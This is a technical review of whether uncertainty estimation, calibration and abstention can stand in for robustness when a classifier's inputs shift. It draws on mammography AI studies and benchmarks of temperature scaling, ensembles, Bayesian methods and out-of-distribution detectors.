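# Uncertainty estimation and abstention under distribution shift as substitutes for robustness

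## What it would mean to replace robustness with knowing when to abstain

Machine learning systems tend to lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from their training data, a difference called distribution shift. A system is robust if its accuracy stays high despite the shift. Robustness has proved hard to achieve, so a second line of work has the more modest aim of building systems that estimate their own uncertainty and abstain (decline to answer) when it is too high. A system that abstained on exactly the inputs it would otherwise get wrong would give no wrong answers, even on data where its accuracy without abstention would be poor.

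In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss breast cancer screening programme that used X-ray machines of three makes. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning greater certainty that the image shows a cancer. The system's maker says the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Scores on images from the programme's Philips machines were about 10 points lower than on the Siemens and GE images, even after adjustment for differences between the women. A single threshold for all three makes therefore flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images as suspicious but only 5.0% of the Philips images, and 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images fell below it. The study was retrospective, so no diagnosis depended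 on the result. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had too little training on Philips images, though they say image processing or image quality may also play a part. Whatever the cause, a low score alone did not show whether the breast was healthy or the image was unfamiliar to the system.

Developers can make the system accurate on Philips images, for instance by training it further, or they can leave its accuracy as it is and have it recognise that it can't read these images reliably, so that a radiologist reads them instead. Blum and colleagues consider further training, a separate threshold for each machine, and withdrawing the AI from some machines. The separate threshold recovered only 4 of the 12 cancers. Withdrawing the AI is a manual form of abstention that covers a whole machine, and it happens only after somebody has collected the follow-up data that reveal the problem.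 A more ambitious approach is to have the system itself decide whether to abstain on each image, so that nobody has to know beforehand that the make of the machine matters.

### Kinds of shift

Whether abstention can help depends on what has changed between training and use. Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, p₀ is the distribution of the training data, and p* is the distribution of the data in use. An input drawn from any distribution other than p₀ is out-of-distribution (OOD).

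Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not, so p₀(x) differs from p*(x) while p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and must then work at night. The change of mammography machine is roughly of this kind, since it changes how the image looks but not whether the woman has cancer. Robustness is at least possible here, because the right answer is among those the system can give, and a better system would give it.

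Semantic shift brings inputs that belong to none of the classes the system learned. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs may meet a fox. Every answer open to it is then wrong, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction at all. Abstention is not a second-best remedy in this case, because accuracy in the ordinary sense is not on offer. (Usage varies: some writers also count changes in the definition or the frequency of a class as semantic shifts.)

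The correct answer can also change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) describes health centres that use slightly different grading scales, so the same image would tend to get a different label in each. The images may not change at all, in which case a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot detect the shift, and a system that is justifiably confident under the old scale will be wrong under the new one. Abstention helps little with this kind of shift unless someone outside the system knows that the grading standard has changed.

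### Confidence and how to measure it

To abstain, a system needs a confidence score for each answer. A neural network classifier usually produces one without extra work. Its last step, the softmax, turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest serves as the confidence in the chosen class. Language models can also state a probability in words (verbalized confidence), or one can ask them the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers agree (output consistency).

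Selective prediction means answering only when the score passes a threshold. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) formally define two measures of the result, coverage and selective risk, in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x), the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the average of the loss times g(x), divided by coverage. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the error rate among the answers given. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but whether it lowers selective risk depends on the quality of the score.

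A model's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The score discriminates well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the predictions:

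ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N the total. Suppose a classifier reads 100 scans. To 60 of them it gives a confidence of 0.95, and it gets 51 of these right, an accuracy of 0.85. To the other 40 it gives a confidence of 0.60, and it gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.75. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

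The classifier's average confidence over all 100 scans is 0.81, and so is its accuracy, so comparing the two averages would not reveal any miscalibration. ECE does reveal it, because it averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example the AUROC is 0.58, which is poor, so abstention lowers the error rate only slightly. If the classifier answers only the 60 scans on which it is more confident, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk falls from 19% to 15% (9 errors in 60).

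Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay where it is. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero. But it gives its errors the same score as its right answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can remove the errors without removing everything else. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. By the formula above, its ECE is 0.40, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1. An investor who acts only on its predictions above 0.5 gets 40% coverage and no errors. In discussing ECE, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that a model which always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated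 but uninformative. In practice, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between calibration and discrimination is generally low, and sometimes close to zero.

For abstention, discrimination is more basic than calibration because it determines whether a good threshold exists. Calibration helps an operator find that threshold. If a score is calibrated, an operator who can tolerate 10% errors can set the threshold at 0.9. With model B, someone must first check a sample of predictions against the correct answers to learn that a score of 0.6 means the prediction is right. This is a small inconvenience on the training distribution, but it may be impossible after a shift, when nobody yet has correct answers for the new inputs.

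### Where the proposal comes from

The option to decline goes back at least to Chow's work in the 1950s on when a classifier should reject an input. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) treats it as a form of safety engineering. An engineer can exclude a hazard from the design, for example by building an airship without hydrogen, and Varshney puts robustness to a mismatch between training and test data in this category. An engineer can also accept that the system will sometimes fail and arrange for it to fail harmlessly, as with an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. The reject option is in this second category because the model abstains when its prediction appears unreliable, and typically a person examines the case instead.

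Later that year, Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out the proposal in the form that most later work on AI safety inherits. Their running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that uses harsh cleaning materials in an office, or meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. They worry less about the error than about the confidence that goes with it. A medical classifier, for example, may give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for inspection. They therefore want a model that often performs well on the new distribution and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

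A robust model stays accurate when the data shift. Replacing robustness with abstention means relying on detecting when the model is no longer accurate. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to think this might work. Recognising failure could in principle be easier than avoiding it, because even if the new data are so different that accurate predictions are hopeless, it may still be possible to estimate how often the model errs. The estimate would only have to be high.

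Many methods for estimating performance on new data assume covariate shift. This assumption is very strong, and it is untestable because testing it would require the correct answers for the new inputs. When it is false, the method can fail silently, so a safety mechanism that relies on it has the same defect as the classifier it was supposed to guard.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness and monitoring as separate problems. Robustness means building systems that withstand hazards, including deliberate attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means identifying hazards, which includes detecting anomalous inputs and calibrating a model's probabilities. The paper calls for models to convey their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they can handle, so that the people in charge know when to trust a system and when to override it. It also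 says that calibration is harder on data unlike the training data than on typical test data. The paper asks for both robustness and monitoring, and does not claim that either could replace the other.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies a recent version for language models, in which a model decides before attempting a question whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Passing a case to a person or another system instead of answering it is called deferral. Unlike plain abstention, deferral relies on that person or system to get the case right.

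### Four conditions

Abstention could replace robustness under a given shift only if four conditions all hold. The confidence signal must still rank errors below correct answers. The threshold operators chose beforehand must still suit the shifted inputs. The system must still answer enough inputs to be useful. Declining to answer, or handing the input over, must itself be safe.

The ranking is open to doubt because the signal usually comes from the same model, and the same training data, as the answers. Varshney explains that classifiers tend to be least confident near the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another. This is sensible where training examples are plentiful, since the boundary runs through the region in which the classes overlap. In parts of the input space with no training examples, the model's built-in assumptions determine where the boundary lies,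 and distance from it means very little. An input can lie far from the boundary, and so receive high confidence, because it is unlike anything in the training data. A sensible overall rate of abstention does not prove that the ranking is still reliable, because, as Yang and colleagues observe, a model can delegate about as often as it should and still delegate the wrong questions.

Even if the ranking survives a shift, the threshold can fail. Suppose a shift adds 0.2 to every score from model B, whose threshold is 0.5. Right answers now score 0.8 and wrong ones 0.6. The AUROC is still 1, but every prediction passes the threshold, and selective risk rises from zero to 60%. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that new scanners and software updates may invalidate a model's thresholds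 while leaving its ability to discriminate intact.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside radiologists in London. The AUROC for telling cancers from normal images was 0.98, the same as on older data, but the threshold, which the team had set on images from 2016, was too sensitive for those from 2023. At one screening service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and the team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. The parallel with abstention is imperfect because the system's score ranks images by suspicion of cancer, not answers by likelihood of error, but a threshold on confidence is exposed to the same drift.

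A system's accuracy limits how many inputs it can answer at a given error rate, however good its confidence signal is. The share of all inputs that it answers correctly is its coverage times one minus its selective risk, and this cannot exceed the accuracy it would have if it answered everything. Coverage is therefore at most that accuracy divided by one minus selective risk. If a shift cuts a classifier's accuracy to 40% and its users tolerate errors in 5% of its answers, it can answer at most 42% of inputs, even with a perfect ranking and a perfect threshold. With a realistic ranking it will answer fewer. Abstention always depends on some robustness remaining, because a system that avoids errors by declining everything is useless. False alarms are also a problem, since operators who receive too many of them stop paying attention. Hendrycks and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and ask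 for detectors that catch most anomalies with few false alarms.

What happens after a system abstains depends largely on things outside the model. Amodei and colleagues note that asking a person is the natural response, but that it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complex, and that there may be no time to ask in time-critical situations. A fast-moving car needs some other action that is safe even without a correct reading of the scene, and such an action may not exist. In screening, a mammogram can wait for a radiologist. But Kelly and colleagues found that their AI could not process every case, so a service that replaced its second reader with the system would still have to keep a human second reader available for the rest.

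## How a classifier's confidence behaves as its inputs change

Abstention works after a distribution shift only if the classifier's confidence falls on the inputs it now gets wrong. Whether it does depends on how the network computes confidence and on how far training controls that computation.

### From scores to probabilities

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, called logits. The softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

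p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.87, so a network can become more confident without changing any of its answers.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) notes that with unlimited data, the model that minimises this loss would be perfectly calibrated. Real training sets are limited, and networks overfit them. When a network already classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, which also raises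 the network's confidence on new inputs, including those it gets wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that depth and width were among the factors that affected calibration.

Training controls a classifier's confidence imperfectly on familiar data and even less away from the training data, because the loss has a term for each training example and none for any other input. Confidence on other inputs is a by-product of weights fitted to the training examples.

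### Confidence far from the training data

In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind, this by-product is extreme confidence, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is an affine function of the input. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region that it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the input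 stays in one region for good. In that region the logit of class k is

z_k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest v_k · x leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns a margin that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1. The result holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same v in the region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

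Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help, since the margin still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier assigns high confidence to inputs far from the training data. The architecture causes this problem, and some other classifiers don't have it. Hein and colleagues also show that in a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance from the input to the training examples, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K as the input moves away from the data.

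The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely. But experiments in the same paper suggest that this limit offers little protection against overconfidence. The researchers scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 8.1. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

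Without scaling, the results are less extreme but still bad for abstention. The same network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 0.83 on smoothed noise. People use confidence to detect foreign inputs because it falls on them, as it did on the house numbers. But an even spread over the ten classes would have given a confidence of 0.10.

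### Ways of correcting the probabilities

The cheapest correction is temperature scaling. After training, one divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give a top probability of 0.67 instead of 0.87. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the predicted class never changes. Practitioners choose the T that minimises cross-entropy loss on familiar data held out from training. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting T was surprisingly effective on most datasets. But T is the same for every input, so it can only correct overall overconfidence or underconfidence. With two classes, changing T also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it leaves discrimination unchanged.

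Other methods average over several versions of the network. For a deep ensemble, one trains M networks on the whole training set, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order, and averages their probabilities:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y|x, θ_m)

where θ_m stands for the weights of network m. The hope is that the members agree on familiar inputs, where the shared training data constrain them, and disagree elsewhere. If one network gives a probability of 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", neither expresses much doubt, but their average does. If all of them make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reveal it. An ensemble of M networks also costs M times as much to train, store and run.

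Bayesian methods start from the observation that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Instead of committing to one setting, a Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over weights given the data D, called the posterior, and averages the predictions over it:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. To classify an input, one draws several sets of weights from the curves and averages their predictions. Storing a centre and a width for each weight takes about twice the memory of an ordinary network.

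Monte Carlo dropout is a simpler approximation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and normally stops when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and averages the probabilities. It needs memory for only one network, but many runs per input.

### Testing the methods under increasing shift

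Ovadia and colleagues compared all of these methods on images, text and advertising data as the test inputs became less and less like the training data. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For text, they trained on posts from ten newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others, which is a semantic shift, and on sentences from an unrelated collection. The advertising task was to predict clicks from 37 million examples, and they replaced more and more of the categorical features with random values.

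Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the shifted versions of three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Advertising: median | Advertising: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
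| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Variational network | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median calibration error by more than half but the upper quartile by only about a third. The temperature that suits familiar images is too low for badly corrupted ones because the network is more overconfident on them. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Good calibration on familiar data therefore did not guarantee good calibration after a shift.

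Ensembles held up best on the images, by the widest margin when the corruption was strong, though their median result on CIFAR-10 was no better than dropout's. On the advertising data, their ECE was no better than an ordinary network's, but they had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.385 for an ordinary network. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it also reflects accuracy, and lower is better. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categorical features. Variational networks were promising on small image tasks, but Ovadia and colleagues found that they were difficult to get working on ImageNet and performed poorly on the advertising data.

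Most of the ensembles' gains came from the first five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles in 2017, similarly found that five networks were significantly better than one and that more than ten added little.

Abstention requires confidence to be lower on shifted inputs than on familiar ones. On text, only the ensembles were consistently less certain about posts from unfamiliar newsgroups than from familiar ones, and temperature scaling raised uncertainty very little. Another test used bacterial DNA sequences, with ten classes in training and sixty unfamiliar classes mixed in at test time. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time, so an operator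 who chose that threshold to keep errors below 10% would have had an error rate above 35%.

Results on images of a completely different kind from the training data depended on the dataset. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits were very confident about images from another dataset, Not-MNIST. The variational network was the main exception, and it also performed best on rotated and shifted digits despite having the lowest accuracy on normal ones. This ranking did not hold on larger tasks. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most uncertainty, even though it was mediocre on corrupted photographs. So a method that does well on one kind of shift may do badly on another.

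### Newer architectures and larger models

The image networks in that benchmark were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Minderer and colleagues repeated the test with 180 models from 16 families, including the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions. These two families were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the corruption grew. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated under strong corruption.

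Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet images remained the best on several shifted test sets, including drawings and sculptures of the same classes. Ovadia and colleagues had found that success on familiar data didn't usually carry over, but they were comparing methods of correcting a given network's probabilities, whereas Minderer and colleagues were comparing architectures. Calibration on familiar data may therefore be a reasonable way to choose an architecture, even if it isn't a reasonable way to choose a correction method.

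It is unclear why the newer families did better. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining (initial training on a large general dataset) fully explained it. One convolutional model had the same ECE, 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture itself is responsible. They also warn that ECE estimates are biased in a way that depends on accuracy. In one of their comparisons, changing the number of groups used to calculate ECE reversed the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

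For the newest models, calibration decayed so slowly that the researchers considered the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem. They compared the total penalty for errors and abstentions for two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. Because the gap in calibration was much smaller than the gap in accuracy, the comparison provides little evidence about models whose calibration has collapsed. It does suggest that, among well-calibrated models, accuracy should be the first criterion for someone who wants fewer errors and abstentions.

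The same question arises for ensembles, since averaging networks also makes them more accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the idea that disagreement between members provides a warning that a single network cannot. They measured uncertainty as

U = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

which is zero when all the probability is on one class and grows as it spreads out. By this measure an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions, which is their disagreement. In the cat-and-dog example each network has U = 0.18 and the average prediction has U = 0.50, so disagreement supplies the remaining 0.32.

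In 13 ensembles of five networks each, Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed almost no more on shifted inputs than on familiar ones when the individual members were equally uncertain about both. Disagreement therefore added little information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. It did rise on shifted data overall, but only because more of those inputs were ones about which the individual members were already uncertain. Ensembles and single networks with the same performance on familiar data also had about the same accuracy and calibration on shifted data. One much wider network had nearly the same Brier score as an ensemble of four small networks, and the two tended to improve on the same images.

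Ovadia and colleagues had also tested capacity, but when they doubled the number of filters in an ordinary network and in a dropout network, they found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. The two findings are compatible. Doubling the filters gives a convolutional layer roughly four times as many weights, whereas an ensemble of ten has ten times as many, and Ovadia and colleagues did not match the single network to the ensemble's performance on familiar data. Abe and colleagues claimed only that an appropriately chosen larger network could match an ensemble. Their main analysis also used fairly mild natural shifts, with most of the corruption results in an appendix, so it bears less directly on the strong corruptions where ensembles had the clearest lead. They do not dispute that an ensemble is better than its own members, but they argue that the improvement is the kind one gets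 from a better model, so ensembles look more like a way of improving accuracy and robustness than an alternative to them.

### Realistic shifts and recalibration

Researchers can vary the strength of artificial corruptions, but a new hospital or camera changes images in other ways. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. One task was to assess breast density in mammograms from scanners absent from the training data. Others involved chest X-rays from a different source, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife cameras in new locations.

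The study tested every combination of five training methods and ten post-hoc calibration methods, which adjust the probabilities after training. The training methods were ordinary cross-entropy, three alternatives that discourage overconfidence, and a combination of two of those alternatives. The combination used label smoothing, which moves a little of each training label's probability from the correct class to the others, and entropy regularisation, which penalises concentrated probabilities. Without post-hoc calibration, the combination had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After post-hoc calibration, no alternative consistently beat ordinary training.

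The best post-hoc methods were fitted using more than familiar data. One way to do this is to distort the held-out images before fitting the correction. A network is usually more overconfident on distorted images, so the fitted temperature is higher than it would be on clean ones, which helps if the real shift has a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the benefit is limited by how closely the distortions match the shifts the system later encounters. If a new scanner makes the network more overconfident than the distortions did, the temperature is still too low. If the images in use are clean, it is too high, and a system with a fixed threshold will decline cases it could have answered. Distorting images also can't prepare a system for a change in the grading standard. No method can be calibrated under every possible shift, so developers who choose distortions have to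 guess what will change.

Roschewitz and colleagues had more success with images unrelated to the task. They added photographs of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten familiar images, and gave each a label that spread the probability evenly over all classes. Temperature scaling on this mixture was at least as good under shift as a recent method designed for shift, and it worked even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

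Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, most clearly for the methods that used texture images. When a single temperature is used, the textures raise it, which offsets overconfidence on shifted images but can make the network underconfident on familiar ones. How much this matters depends on how often the shift occurs. A hospital that uses its old scanner for most patients could refer many ordinary images to radiologists to get better warnings on a few unusual ones.

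Ensembles that averaged the predictions of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Under shift, calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average, but on familiar data it worked worse. The texture images often made the ensembles' calibration worse, especially on familiar data.

The best results came from ensembles of models that started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of foundation models to pretraining rather than size. In their experiments, larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, so the advantage of size that Minderer and colleagues saw under corruption may not hold for all models or shifts. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared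 models with and without it, so their findings on pretraining do not directly conflict.

### Training on noise

Another approach aims to train the network to be less confident on inputs unlike its training data, without knowing in advance what those inputs will look like. Hein and colleagues added smoothed noise images to the training set and penalised the network for any confidence about them. They also searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and penalised that confidence too. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise, the level of an even guess among the ten classes, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on images of house numbers. The error rate on familiar images also fell slightly.

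The method barely changed confidence on photographs closer to the training data. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other classes, and went from 0.74 to 0.75 on pictures of classrooms. The theorem also still applied. Scaling up noise could raise the classifier's confidence to 99.9%, though the median factor needed was now 45.

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, attribute part of a network's overconfidence to the random weights from which training starts. They therefore train the network on random noise with random labels before it sees any real data. Since there is nothing to learn from such labels, the network should begin its real training without strong confidence in any class. They present the method as particularly relevant when the training set is small for the network's capacity, which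 is when overfitting is most likely. A paper on this work, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from KAIST, the Korean university where the two researchers worked.

In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to estimate its uncertainty, with a noise-based curriculum. They report that this method consistently outperformed earlier ones across a range of benchmarks. For either approach, low confidence on noise would be weak evidence that the system can be trusted to abstain. Photographs that resemble the training data but belong to none of the classes are a harder test, and Hein and colleagues' network remained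 about as confident on them as before.

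## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier's confidence reflects its choice among the classes it knows, so any drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs is only a side effect. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection directly estimates whether an input is unlike the training data. If the detector flags an input as OOD, the system abstains, however confident the classifier is.

### Scores and thresholds

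A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for inputs like the training data, and flags the input if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. Developers usually have no examples of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive, so they set λ using familiar data, for instance so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass.

AUROC again measures the quality of the ranking, but here it is the chance that a random foreign input scores higher than a random familiar one. It doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right.

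AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, so researchers also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR@95). Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts foreign inputs as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of foreign ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts familiar inputs as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

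False alarms matter most when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 30% of the familiar images. It raises 3,065 alarms, and only 95 of them, about 3%, are for foreign images.

### Near and far shifts

Some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are much easier to detect than others. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguishes near-OOD data, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from far-OOD data, which also come from an obviously different domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, *OpenOOD* treats photographs of other objects as near-OOD and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes as far-OOD.

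Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, deciding which other classes are close to them in meaning is hard. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, so near shifts on ImageNet are harder to detect partly by definition.

A person may also judge distance from the training data by features that the detector doesn't use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that a classifier that relies on texture, colour or background can be confident about a dataset that is far from the training data in another model's features. Detection fails when the input resembles the known classes in the features the classifier uses.

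### Scores computed from a classifier

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

S(x) = −max_k p_k

This is the classifier's ordinary confidence with the sign reversed. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the logits z_k before the softmax:

S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energy scores are −2.4 and −12.4. The energy score therefore depends on the overall level of the logits. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger logits.

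Other scores use the features h(x), the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer passes to its final classification step. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the average features μ_c of the training examples in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that variation:

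S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, moving 2 units in a direction where their standard deviation is 2 adds 1 to the score, while moving the same distance in a direction where it is 1 adds 4. The method works best if each class forms a roughly Gaussian cluster.

Nearest-neighbour detection doesn't need this assumption. One scales every feature vector to length one, giving u(x), and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

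S(x) = ‖u(x) − u_(k)‖

The price is that the system must store and search the features of its training data.

### Training on sample outliers

Hein and colleagues trained a network to be unconfident about noise. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, does the same with real data from outside the task. The training loss becomes

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over the training data + α × average of CE(f(x′), u) over the outliers

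where CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the classifier, α sets the weight of the outliers, and u gives every class the same probability. Low confidence then serves as the sign of a foreign input.

How well training with outliers works depends on which outliers are used. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outliers resembling one of their near-OOD test sets. The classifier had the highest AUROC of any method on near-OOD inputs, 0.883, but only 0.814 on far-OOD inputs, lower than the scores of several methods that use no outliers.

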